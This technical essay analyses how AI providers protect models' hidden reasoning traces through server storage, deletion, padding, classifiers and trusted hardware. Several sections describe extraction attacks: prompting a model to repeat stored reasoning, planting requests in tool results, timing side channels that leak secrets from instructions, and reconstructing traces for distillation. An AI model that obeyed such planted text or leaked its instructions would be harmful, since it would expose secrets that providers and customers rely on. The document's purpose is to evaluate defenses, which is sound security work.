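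Even when the server stores the complete history, the client still controls parts of each request. Google's Interactions API keeps the inputs and outputs, but the client supplies the system instruction and tools again with every request. OpenAI likewise applies top-level instructions only to the request that contains them. A distiller can therefore leave a stored conversation about office chairs untouched and add a new instruction to copy out the earlier reasoning. The client also chooses the model in the request and could pick a less guarded one.

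OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives public rules for some of these cases, although its changelog doesn't mention them. The API removes earlier reasoning if a customer changes organization, switches to another model family or moves to a less capable model. From GPT-6.2 onward, it also removes reasoning if the client edits or inserts content before it, or if the application reports a different end user. The last check matters for a company that serves thousands of people through one account. OpenAI's history check is looser than Anthropic's, because deleting whole messages doesn't trigger it by itself.

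### What OpenAI and Google keep

| Service and mode | What the provider stores for the conversation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, stored response (the default) | The response, for 30 days |
| OpenAI, conversation object | All its items, until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI, `store` set to false | No lasting record |
| Google Interactions API, paid (stored by default) | The interaction, for 55 days |
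| Google Interactions API, free (stored by default) | The interaction, for 1 day |
| Google Interactions API, `store` set to false | No interaction record |

Setting `store` to false doesn't erase every copy. OpenAI normally keeps separate abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. Background requests also leave data on disk for about ten minutes so the client can collect the result. Google doesn't allow background requests with storage turned off.

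A customer can't freely move reasoning between OpenAI's two modes. The developer in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* asked for an encrypted copy of stored reasoning and got the error "Encrypted content cannot be requested for persisted responses." The refusal makes sense as a security measure, since an export function would let any stored trace return to the client as an encrypted block. It also means the customer loses the reasoning when the record expires, even if they saved all the visible text. In the reverse case, the developer in *Requests API does not support manual context management?* sent back a reasoning identifier after a request with storage turned off, and the server found nothing under it.

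Google seems to store conversations mainly for convenience. Google's overview says that the API returns the model's reasoning steps to the client, and its guide to Gemini thinking says that every such step has a signature. So the client apparently still receives an encrypted copy of the reasoning when the server stores the conversation. If so, storage saves developers from resending the history, but an attacker could still obtain the encrypted copy from the client.

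Server storage also makes customers more dependent on the provider. API Evangelist argues that the more an application relies on state it doesn't hold, the more its developers are building on one company's interface rather than on a model. Stored interactions can expire as well, and a developer in the forum thread *Interactions API* points out that in a long conversation, the server might have deleted an interaction from seven responses earlier while the latest one still exists.

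### The cost of storing every trace

Take a trace of 12,000 tokens, the length that Panfilov and colleagues used in their price estimate. At about four bytes per token, it fills 48 kB. A provider that produced a billion of them a day would need

10⁹ × 48 kB = 48 TB a day

before making any backup copies. Thirty days of traces come to 1.44 petabytes (1,440 TB), and three copies to 4.3 petabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, those three copies cost about $86,000 a month. By comparison, at the 7.2 cents per trace that Panfilov and colleagues estimated, having a small Claude model copy out a billion traces would cost $72 million. The storage figure is probably too high as well, because many traces are much shorter and text compresses well.

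Disk space is therefore a weak reason for sending traces to the client. The calculation leaves out the work of finding one small record among 30 billion while a user waits, and Panfilov and colleagues expect a stateful design to make the API significantly more complex. The Codex change note cites extra latency as a reason OpenAI's own coding agent stopped storing requests in September 2025. Sending blocks back and forth also uses bandwidth. With traces of this size, the 210 block submissions in a task with twenty function calls total about 13 MB in Base64, whereas an identifier has 51 characters.

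Regional rules complicate the database further. OpenAI lets customers choose among ten storage regions, but it can run models in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a customer chooses one of the other seven, a trace may be generated in one part of the world and have to be stored in another. OpenAI charges 10% more for eligible newer models when customers use these regional services.

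The provider must also delete every copy of a trace on time, and customers may want it deleted sooner. Google lets customers delete an interaction at any time, but only if they still have its identifier. A central store is also a more attractive target for a break-in than blocks scattered across customers' machines, because the provider's servers must be able to read everything in it.

### Customers who forbid storage

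Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider cannot keep the trace on the server because it has promised not to retain the customer's content. For the model to use the trace later, the client has to store it.

OpenAI's promise has limits. Its servers may keep encrypted numerical data from the model's processing of a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating the work. Some features, including conversation objects, may store content even for customers who have the arrangement.

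These contracts also make server storage less useful against distillers. OpenAI has to approve a customer for zero data retention, but according to its guide, developers can set `store` to false for an ordinary request and receive encrypted blocks. If stored traces became harder to extract, a distiller would use this stateless mode instead. To prevent this, the provider would have to offer encrypted blocks only to vetted customers, and ordinary developers would lose the stateless option.

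Storing data under the customer's control doesn't resolve the conflict. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for misuse across several requests while preserving zero data retention. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it under keys that the customer controls. That protects the customer's data from OpenAI, but it can't keep a trace secret from the customer, who could use the key to read it. To prevent that, OpenAI would first have to encrypt the trace with its own key, creating another encrypted block.

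A provider could also send the encrypted trace to the client and keep a separate random key for each trace on its server. For a billion traces a day, 32-byte keys take up 32 GB, compared with 48 TB for the traces themselves. Deleting a key makes the client's copy unreadable. The provider would hold no customer content, but it would still hold a record for every trace, which a strict customer might also object to.

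### Deleting the trace after each turn

Panfilov and colleagues also ask whether keeping traces private is worth the effort. A provider could let the model reason before each answer and then delete the trace without returning it.

The trace can't be deleted after the first request in the weather query, because both requests belong to one turn and the model still needs the trace when the temperature arrives. A workable version deletes the trace after the final answer, so someone still has to hold it until then. OpenAI's rule for its open gpt-oss models follows this pattern.

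Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, offers several settings for how much reasoning history to keep with Alibaba's Qwen models. "Preserved" keeps reasoning from all turns, "interleaved" keeps only the reasoning since the user's last message, and "disabled" keeps none. Fireworks advises developers who train a model with its reasoning history to run it with the same setting they used in training.

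Newer commercial models tend to keep more of their earlier reasoning. Those that read all of it by default include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's recent Opus models, Sonnet from version 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models. Older Claude models use only the reasoning from the last turn.

Both companies let developers leave out older reasoning, but these settings only control what the model receives as input. The client keeps its reasoning blocks and can keep sending them, so an attacker can still try them elsewhere. Deleting a trace from the server protects it only if the server never sends out a copy, or if it destroys the key that decrypts the copy.

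### What the earlier reasoning is worth

Deleting the trace may hurt performance in long tasks much more than the 3% gain that OpenAI measured on SWE-bench in 2025 would suggest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. The benchmark's standard software discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. It also lost the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

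OpenAI first kept the reasoning, and the model then spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. Replacing the cutoff with compaction improved performance further. Together, the two changes raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, against an estimated 48% for the average human tester, and cut output tokens to about one-sixth. OpenAI published only the combined score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning. A game learned by trial and error is also close to the worst case for discarding reasoning, and the loss could be close to zero for a series of unrelated questions.

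OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends keeping earlier reasoning when a task's goals and assumptions stay the same, and dropping it when it is no longer relevant. Anthropic warns that irrelevant material in a long conversation makes a model less focused.

Deleting a trace also affects prompt caching, because a server can reuse its earlier work only up to the first change in the text. Suppose a conversation has 10,000 tokens, then a 12,000-token trace, then another 5,000 tokens, and that a cached token costs a quarter of the normal price, as it did for o4-mini in 2025. Resending everything costs as much as 6,750 uncached tokens. If the server deletes the trace, it can reuse the first 10,000 tokens but must process the last 5,000 again, which raises the cost of the next request to 7,500. Every later request then costs 3,750 for the same text. Deletion is therefore cheaper overall by the second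 request, unless the model has to redo the reasoning. Writing another 12,000 tokens would cancel the savings from at least four requests, and from many more at usual prices, because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, moving from its older interface to the Responses API raised the cached share of input from 40% to 80%. At o4-mini's discount for cached input, that cuts the cost of input by about 43%. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input tokens when the history is stored on the server and the client sends only an identifier.

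### Who can still reach the trace

| Design | Distiller | Finder | Planter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace on the server, identifier on the client | Can still question the model about its own stored traces | Stopped by the account check | Stopped, unless the victim shares the account |
| Trace deleted after the turn | Has only until the end of the turn | Stopped, if the server sends no copy | Can't carry a planted trace into a later turn |

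If the model runs on the provider's server, keeping the trace there or deleting it leaves no trace on the device for its owner to find. If the model runs on the device, the trace is in the device's memory while the model writes it, so deleting it afterward is too late to keep it from the owner.

Server storage protects honest customers well because their published transcripts would contain identifiers that strangers can't use. However, someone who legitimately resumed a shared session couldn't use its reasoning either.

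A distiller using its own account may still be able to extract a trace stored on the server, because the model has to read its earlier reasoning on the next turn and could be persuaded to reveal it. Panfilov and colleagues explain this themselves, so their claim that server storage "fundamentally precludes replay and extraction attacks" is too strong for this case. Deleting the trace removes that opportunity once the turn is over, but during a turn with function calls, the distiller can still hide a request for the reasoning in a function's result. Neither design protects reasoning that the model writes into its visible answer, as Claude did in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

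## What can be learned without breaking the encryption

A model can write its reasoning trace into an answer even if the provider encrypts the trace soundly, binds it to one conversation or never lets it leave the server. Outsiders can also learn something from how long the model reasoned, or train another model to write reasoning that fits the answer, and none of this requires the encryption key.

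### The model can repeat what it reads

The most basic limit on secrecy follows from three premises:

1. To use its earlier reasoning, the model has to receive it in readable form.
2. The customer writes part of the text that the same model receives.
3. The model can repeat text that it receives.

If all three are true, cryptography protects the trace only until it reaches the model. After that, secrecy depends on the model not repeating the trace, and on filters that catch the trace if it does.

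The server decrypts a returned block because the model can't use encrypted reasoning. A provider can drop old reasoning, though this somewhat hurts performance on long tasks. The current trace is still in the model's context while it writes the answer. Saving the model's internal numbers instead of the words wouldn't help, because the model normally computes those numbers from the trace and can repeat the trace from them just as well.

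Keeping customers out of the prompt is also hard. Context binding stops them from changing what came before a block, but they must still be able to add messages to continue the conversation. During tool use, the client also writes the function's result. A company could build an application whose users only pick from a menu, so those users couldn't write their own prompts, but the company itself would still write to the model through the API.

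Language models copy text easily. They need this ability to quote a contract or carry a number from one step to the next, so a provider can't train it away without ruining the model. Training can only teach the model when not to copy, and the model will sometimes get this wrong. OpenAI's automated attacks still recovered earlier reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time, a far higher success rate than an attacker would have trying to forge a block's tag.

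A filter outside the model doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The server has both the trace and the answer, so it can compare them and block long word-for-word matches. Panfilov and colleagues count such filters among the defenses that someone attacking a strong model would have to get past. But a good answer often shares content with the trace. Suppose someone asks how many numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both, and wants to see the working. The answer and the trace both have to include 33 + 19. A filter that blocked every overlap would block correct answers, while one that blocked only long exact matches would miss paraphrases. Filters can therefore stop most word-for-word copying, but they can't guarantee that the substance of a trace stays hidden.

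### Making disclosure expensive

Against a distiller, it is enough to make each trace slow and expensive to get.

Anthropic has deployed a defense of this kind. Its *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk and can decline one before or during the answer. The refusal names a category, such as `reasoning_extraction`, which covers requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in the response text. Honest developers can trigger it too, for example by including a "reasoning" field in an output template. Anthropic suggests that they instead ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, or read the summary.

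Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the model has written nothing. It doesn't do this for refusals about cyberattacks, for example. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it charges only in categories where it measured few false alarms as of September 2026.

A rough calculation shows how charging for failures changes the price of a trace. Assume that every attempt contains 12,000 input tokens at $10 per million, or 12 cents, and that attempts succeed independently at the rates OpenAI measured for its own models:

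- At 54.0%, an attacker needs about 1.9 attempts per trace and pays 22 cents. Ten thousand traces cost about $2,200.
- At 0.2%, an attacker needs 500 attempts and pays $60. Ten thousand traces cost $600,000.

If refusals were free and every failure were a refusal, the second attacker would pay for only one attempt in 500, or 12 cents per trace. The calculation leaves out output tokens and banned accounts, which would raise the cost, and caching discounts, which would lower it. It also treats OpenAI's average as a rate per attempt, although a skilled attacker would repeat whatever worked. Still, $60 per trace could make bulk extraction too expensive, while someone who wants one particular trace might be willing to pay it.

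Many of Anthropic's other refusals trigger an automatic retry on a different model if the developer has asked for one. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for `reasoning_extraction`, so the refusal stands by default. That seems wise, because attackers used a less guarded model in July.

However, Anthropic lists only six models that may refuse for this reason: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5. Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 aren't on the list, so this refusal category doesn't appear to be what protects their traces.

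Many applications display an answer while the model is still writing it, so if a classifier is triggered halfway through, the client already has the first half. Anthropic tells developers to discard such partial output, but a distiller has no reason to do so. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI has added checks that hold back streamed output when it might expose reasoning. This keeps that output from reaching the client, but honest users may wait longer for text flagged by mistake.

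Function calls also need to be scanned, since they too are text that the model sends to the client. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI's classifiers now scan a function call's arguments before the caller receives them.

O’Shei, a software blogger, objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because customers pay for it and because, in a long automated task, it often gives the first sign that the model has stopped following its instructions. A user who can't see it may notice only after the model has done something destructive. Anthropic partly meets this need with progress updates, short notes that recent models can write between function calls to say what they found and what they will do next. But the customer receives only a summary of each note, and the model may skip the note. A model that has stopped following its instructions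 might also leave out what the user needs to know.

### Block length, token counts and response time

Outsiders can tell roughly how much a model reasoned, even if it never repeats a word of its trace. A longer trace makes the encrypted block larger, raises the token count that the API reports, and delays the answer. Each of these is a side channel, meaning it leaks information through a by-product such as size or timing.

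The amount of reasoning a model does can depend on a secret. Matthew Green tested this for his post on Cryptography Engineering. He put a secret byte into an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. In each trial, one bit of the byte determined how much the model had to reason, while the visible answer stayed the same. Over 80 trials, ten for each of the eight bits, the length of the encrypted blocks indicated whether a bit was 0 or 1. The response time gave a very similar signal, so an attacker wouldn't need the blocks and could measure the delay as an ordinary user of a chat application.

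This channel is too slow to be useful for distillation. At ten trials per bit, recovering a 48,000-byte trace (384,000 bits) would take almost four million requests. A 128-bit password would take only 1,280, so the channel does threaten short secrets that a developer gives the model and expects it to keep from the application's users.

Green also hoped to recover the hidden instructions that providers give their models. He concluded that GPT and Claude have no such instructions when developers use them through the API, although both will invent plausible ones if someone insists. A timing signal may therefore come from something the model made up.

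As Green points out, better encryption can't fix this, because the leak comes from the reasoning itself. A provider could check whether a question involves a secret before the model starts reasoning, but the check may itself require reasoning.

### Padding and the bill

Padding hides a block's exact length. Before encrypting a trace, the server adds filler to bring the block to one of a few fixed sizes, so the client can't tell how much of it is real. The server also records the true length inside the encrypted text so that it can remove the filler after decryption.

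The table compares three padding rules for traces of 1,200, 9,000 and 48,000 bytes. It assumes no trace exceeds 256,000 bytes and leaves out the small fixed overhead of encryption.

| Rule | Sizes sent, in bytes | Total | Number of possible sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1,200; 9,000; 48,000 | 58,200 | Up to 256,000 |
| Round up to a multiple of 4,000 | 4,000; 12,000; 48,000 | 64,000 (10% more) | 64 |
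| Round up to 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and so on, doubling each time | 4,000; 16,000; 64,000 | 84,000 (44% more) | 7 |
| Always send 256,000 | 256,000 each time | 768,000 (13 times as much) | 1 |

With seven sizes, a single block reveals at most 2.8 bits (log₂ 7) about the length of its trace, compared with as many as 18 bits without padding. If trace lengths are spread evenly between one size and the next, the doubling rule adds about a third to the traffic on average. The client sends blocks repeatedly, so the extra traffic grows as the task goes on. For a task with twenty function calls and a 48,000-byte trace before each, the rule would raise the total upload of blocks from about 13 MB to about 18 MB. Sending the extra data costs little compared with running the model.

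Rounding hides small differences in size but not large ones. If a secret determines whether a calculation is brief or very long, the two possible traces will have different padded sizes under every rule except the last.

More seriously, providers charge for the whole trace by the token, so a customer can work out the trace's length from the reported token counts, however well the provider pads the block. Anthropic's clients can also set a strict limit on output, including reasoning, and can tell from the response when the model has reached it.

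The provider could charge for the padded length, but customers would then pay about a third more for reasoning under the doubling rule. A flat price per request would hide the length from the bill, but customers with easy questions would subsidize those with hard ones. Neither change would hide the response time. To hide that, the server would have to delay finished answers until a fixed time, so an answer ready after 9 seconds might arrive after 16.

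Padding is more useful against people who don't see the bill. With padding, someone who finds a published transcript couldn't tell which question required the most reasoning, unless the transcript also records token counts.

### Eavesdroppers on the network

Someone who only watches network traffic can also exploit size and timing, as McDonald and Bar Or (2025) examined at Microsoft in *Whisper Leak*. Chatbots usually stream an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Standard web encryption hides the words, but an eavesdropper can still see each piece's size and arrival time.

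McDonald and Bar Or used these patterns to infer the topic of a user's prompt for 28 widely used models. Their classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure where 100% means finding every conversation on the chosen topic with no false alarms. Precision remained high even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, so an eavesdropper could pick out the few people who discuss a forbidden subject.

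An eavesdropper can infer the user's topic from the pattern of text that the server streams. A hidden reasoning trace leaks less this way. When Claude returns no summary, Anthropic's server sends the encrypted reasoning as a single block instead of streaming it. The eavesdropper sees a pause and then the block, whose size reveals the total amount of reasoning but not the pace at which it was produced.

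OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have deployed defenses against the attack, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*, which found no sign that anyone had used it outside research. Another study in Schneier on Security's round-up *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) evaluates two defenses. One pads each packet so that its size reveals less about its content. The other sends several tokens together, which gives an eavesdropper fewer sizes and times to measure but makes the text appear in larger chunks. Both are easier to adopt than padded bills, because the eavesdropper has no account with the provider and receives no token count.

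### Rebuilding the reasoning from the answer

A distiller may not need the real trace. A made-up one could teach a student model nearly as well, provided that it leads sensibly from the question to the right answer. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They call their method trace inversion:

1. They collected traces and answers for 10,000 public questions from R1, an open model by DeepSeek that shows its reasoning. A second model condensed each trace into a summary in the style of GPT-5.4 mini's.
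2. They trained an inversion model to work backward from the question, summary and answer to the trace.
3. They put 10,000 different questions to GPT-5.4 mini and recorded its answers and summaries. The inversion model then wrote a trace for each.
4. They trained a student model on the questions, the reconstructed traces and GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

In the second step, training minimizes

−log p(t | x, b, y)

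where x is the question, b the summary, y the answer and t the real trace from R1. The value is small when the inversion model considers the real trace probable. For the question about multiples of 3 and 5, the model would see the question, the two-line summary and "40", and would learn to write out the counting in between. The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, or less than two cents each.

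The main results are for the student model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MATH500 contains 500 competition math problems, and JEEBench covers math, physics and chemistry.

| Training material for the student | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the student as it was) | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
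| Traces reconstructed from answers alone | 71.8% | 41.6% |
| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 76.0% | 43.7% |

The rise from 68.4% to 76.0% that Zhang and colleagues emphasize overstates the method's benefit, because training on bare answers made the student worse. The gain over the untrained student is 4.8 points. The gain over a student trained on R1's traces, which anyone can obtain without using GPT-5.4 mini, is 3.8 points, or 19 problems out of 500. On JEEBench, there is no gain over the student trained on R1's traces. For a second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1's traces worked better than the reconstructed ones on both tests.

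This isn't very surprising, since R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests and had little to learn from it. A distiller would use the method on a model much stronger than any open one. Zhang and colleagues imitated that situation by replacing R1 with a much weaker open model in the first step. When the Qwen student was trained on the weak model's own traces, its scores fell to 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench. When it was instead trained on reconstructions from an inversion model that had learned from those same traces, it scored 73.2% and 31.6%. GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries clearly helped, although the student ended up only 2 to 3 points above where it had started.

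With R1 back in the first step, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised the student's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%. Real distillation campaigns run to millions of exchanges, but nobody has shown that the improvement continues at that scale.

The summaries are poor training material by themselves, but they help the inversion model. Without them, the student gained less than a point on MATH500, though it still gained 13 points on JEEBench. Withholding summaries would therefore make reconstruction somewhat harder, but it would also take them away from every customer who reads them.

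### How much exact traces are worth

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much perfect secrecy would protect, using R1 as the target because its real traces are available for comparison. With the weak open model as their helper, they reconstructed traces about 81% as long as the real ones, with many of the same words. The real traces raised the Qwen student's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 43.7%, and the reconstructed traces raised it to 36.3%. In this experiment, perfectly hiding the real traces would have denied a distiller only about half of the gain.

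In OpenAI's November study, the advantage of exact traces lasted through further training. O'Shei describes that training as light reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and a program rewards successful attempts.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) reached a different conclusion. It argues that researchers usually test a defense right after distillation, while a real distiller would go on training. When the team added reinforcement learning, simple attacks using data that current APIs provide improved a student's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden traces. Panfilov also led the replay study, so he is reporting that a simpler method can match the one he publicized. Both results may be right. OpenAI measured cybersecurity skills while this team measured reasoning, and a longer course of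 reinforcement learning could erase an advantage that survives a short one.

*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* offers an explanation of what distillation contributes. Reinforcement learning is better at raising the chance that a model solves a problem on the first attempt. Distillation is more efficient at extending the reasoning boundary, the range of problems that the model can solve at all when it has several attempts. If a student solves a hard problem with probability p in each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

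1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward that success and make it more common, but it has nothing to reward if the student never succeeds. A defense that keeps a student's first-attempt score low may therefore still have failed if the stolen material raised the chance of success on many problems from 0% to 1%. First-attempt scores may thus understate what distillers gain from real or reconstructed traces.

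Providers could also rewrite the reasoning they show customers so that it makes poor training data. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) does this by placing each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People can follow reasoning in this order, but models learn from it less well. Zhang and colleagues reply that a distiller can ignore the rewritten reasoning and reconstruct a trace from the answers.

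Reconstruction can't recover facts that the question, summary and answer don't imply. For example, it won't produce a password that a coding assistant listed in its trace, or show how a model really decided to refuse a request. Perfect secrecy would therefore still be very useful to a customer whose transcript someone else might find, and to a provider that wants to hide how its safeguards work. It would be less useful for stopping others from copying a model's skill at mathematics.

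Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defenses against that kind of copying may work better on whole batches of requests than on single answers. A provider would have to recognize which requests belong together, and distillers work to prevent this. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

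## Trusted execution on hardware the client owns

When a model runs on a customer's own machine, the provider no longer handles each request, and the owner can inspect the memory as it runs. The usual proposal for keeping data secret from the owner is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area inside the processor.

### How a TEE keeps a secret

The hardware in a trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates part of the memory and blocks attempts to read it from outside. Phones with Arm's TrustZone, for example, have a normal state for the main operating system and its apps, and a secure state for a small second operating system. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TZ-LLM* that the hardware must also block reads by components such as AI accelerators, which can access memory without going through the main processor.

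Isolation doesn't help against an owner who bypasses the processor and reads the memory chips directly. Memory encryption addresses this by having the processor encrypt data when writing it to memory and decrypt it when reading it back. Intel's TDX does this for a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the software that manages the virtual machine never holds the keys. TrustZone isolates memory but doesn't encrypt it, so TZ-LLM isn't designed to resist physical attacks on memory.

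Measured start-up ties secrets to a particular program. As the TEE loads a program, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement. If the owner alters the program to print its secrets, the measurement changes. The hardware can sign the measurement so that a remote provider can send secrets only to a program it recognizes.

Sealed storage keeps a secret while the power is off. The TEE encrypts the secret with a key that only approved software on that chip can use. TZ-LLM puts two items in the device's ordinary storage:

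Enc(K_model, weights) and Enc(K_TEE, K_model)

The device stores the model, encrypted with a model key, and that key, encrypted with K_TEE, which the hardware protects. The owner can copy both items but can't decrypt either without K_TEE. Sealing data this way doesn't ensure that it is current. The owner can restore an older file, and the TEE will accept it unless it also has a counter that can only go up.

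### Opening an encrypted trace on the client

Suppose the company that uses a model to check its bills won't let its accounts database leave the building. A large model on the provider's server could work out how to check a suspicious bill, and a smaller model on the company's computer could continue from that reasoning. The provider would encrypt the trace so that only a program in the computer's TEE could decrypt it.

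| Step | What happens | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | The TEE loads the provider's program and proves what it has loaded; the provider sends a decryption key | The program, unless the provider encrypts it; the times and sizes of messages |
| 2. Delivery | The encrypted trace arrives and waits on the disk | Its size; the owner can also delete it or swap in an older one |
| 3. Opening | The program decrypts the trace in protected memory | That the program is running, and how much memory it uses |
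| 4. Reasoning | The local model reads the trace and writes more reasoning | How long this takes, and any data that goes to a chip outside the TEE |
| 5. Tool use | The model looks up the order in the company's database | The whole query; the owner also controls the result |
| 6. Answer | "Do not pay" leaves the TEE | The whole answer |

In step 4, the model's key-value cache has to stay in the TEE along with the words of the trace. This cache is a large set of numbers that saves a running model from reprocessing text it has already read. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenTEE* that the cache encodes the meaning of that text, and that someone who reads it may be able to reconstruct hidden instructions.

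In step 5, the model has to reveal part of its thinking to act. A search for recent changes to the supplier's bank details shows the owner what the model suspects. The owner can also add text to the search result asking the model to copy out its earlier reasoning. The TEE can't prevent the model from complying, because the answer leaves through the permitted output channel.

Running the model locally also makes such attempts cheaper. At a 0.2% success rate, the owner needs roughly 500 attempts on average, which would cost $60 through an API. On the owner's computer, at 30 seconds each, they take about four hours and cost only electricity. The program in the TEE could count attempts and stop after ten, but without the one-way counter, the owner could reset the count by restoring an earlier state.

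If the owner sees only answers, the design can still protect the trace and the local model's weights. A thief who copies the disk gets only encrypted files, and malware that takes over the operating system can't read the trace from memory. Anyone trying to distill the model would have to get it to reveal the trace or reconstruct one from its answers, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov did with GPT-5.4 mini.

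Keeping the model and the trace on the provider's server protects them at least as well as trusted hardware on the client's premises, with far less effort. The client-side design is worth considering only when the work has to happen on site because the data can't leave, the connection is unreliable or a delay would be dangerous.

### Displayed text and the precedent of video

No TEE can hide text that its owner is supposed to read. The TEE could send the text to the screen by a path the operating system can't intercept, but the owner could still photograph the screen.

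Film companies have faced this problem for decades, since they too send a secret to a device whose owner may want to copy it. Abdollahi and colleagues name Widevine, Google's copy-protection system, as a typical use of TrustZone. At Widevine's highest security level, the TEE decrypts and decodes the film and passes the pictures toward the screen without exposing them to the rest of the device. Another system, HDCP, encrypts the signal sent by cable from a player to a television.

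These protections have a mixed record. In 2010 someone published the HDCP master key, which allowed anyone to generate valid device keys. In 2019 the researcher David Buchanan broke Widevine's lowest level, which runs in software without a TEE. Streaming services commonly limit devices at that level to lower picture quality, so a break there exposes less valuable copies. An AI provider could similarly keep its best models off weakly protected devices.

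Text is harder than movies to protect from cameras. Filming a screen loses picture quality, but a phone can recover nearly exact text from a photograph.

The comparison with film piracy is more encouraging for hidden traces than for weights. One good copy of a film or a model's weights can supply everyone who wants it, whereas a distiller needs thousands of traces.

### What client devices offer

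| Technology | Where it exists | Memory available | Who can install code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | Most Android phones | Up to eight unbroken regions, usually reserved at start-up | Mainly the device maker and its partners |
| Intel SGX | Older Intel consumer processors and current Xeon server processors | Up to 128 MB on early consumer chips; much more on servers | Application developers |
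| Apple's Secure Enclave | iPhones, iPads and recent Macs | A small area for Apple's security software | Apple |
| Arm CCA | Research prototypes, as of April 2026 | As much as the device has free | Outside developers, by design |
| Confidential virtual machines and GPUs | Servers | A whole virtual machine and nearly all of the GPU's memory | Whoever sets up the virtual machine |

TrustZone is the most widespread trusted execution environment on phones, but device makers built it for small tasks such as checking fingerprints. Most outside developers can't install programs in it. An app can create a key in Apple's Secure Enclave and use it to sign data, but the app can't run its own code there, so an AI company other than Apple couldn't open a trace inside the enclave.

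SGX once gave outside developers a TEE on ordinary PCs. Intel removed it from its consumer Core processors, starting with the 11th generation in 2021, and kept it in server chips. As a result, newer PCs couldn't play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, because the discs' copy protection on PCs relied on SGX. A provider that depends on a TEE in its customers' machines also risks the chip maker removing it from later processors.

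Android can also run virtual machines that its main operating system can't read. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, this protection depends on Android's hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, so the provider has to trust it. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) would enforce the separation in hardware and let protected programs use as much memory as the device can spare, but no chips with CCA were on sale when *AgenTEE* appeared.

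Servers are much better equipped for trusted execution than client devices. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, have a confidential mode that extends a protected virtual machine onto the GPU. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) describes how Apple combines such GPUs with Intel TDX to process iPhone users' requests in Google's data centers. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in that fleet. A provider would find it hard to keep a similar record of millions of people's phones and laptops.

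### Running a whole model in the protected area

Wang, Shi and colleagues put entire language models in TrustZone. They tested the system on an Orange Pi, a small computer with a phone-like chip.

Memory was the first obstacle, because a compressed Llama-3-8B takes up about 8 GB, a third of the memory in even the best-equipped phones. The TEE can't reserve that much permanently, and allocating it on demand is slow because TrustZone needs contiguous memory and has to move other programs' data out of the way. In a simple version of the system, preparation added 11.6 seconds before the first word appeared. TZ-LLM avoids much of this delay by loading and decrypting later layers while the model computes with the earlier ones.

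The second obstacle was the AI accelerator, which ordinary apps also need. Without it, the model took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt. The accelerator's control software has about 60,000 lines of code, and if it ran in the TEE, any bug in it could expose the secrets. The researchers moved only about 1,000 lines into the TEE, enough to start a protected job and receive the result.

TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to produce the first token than the same models outside the TEE, and generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. That is a modest slowdown for protecting the weights, the cache and the intermediate results. However, the model's output still goes to an ordinary app, so to protect a reasoning trace, the program in the TEE would have to release only the answer.

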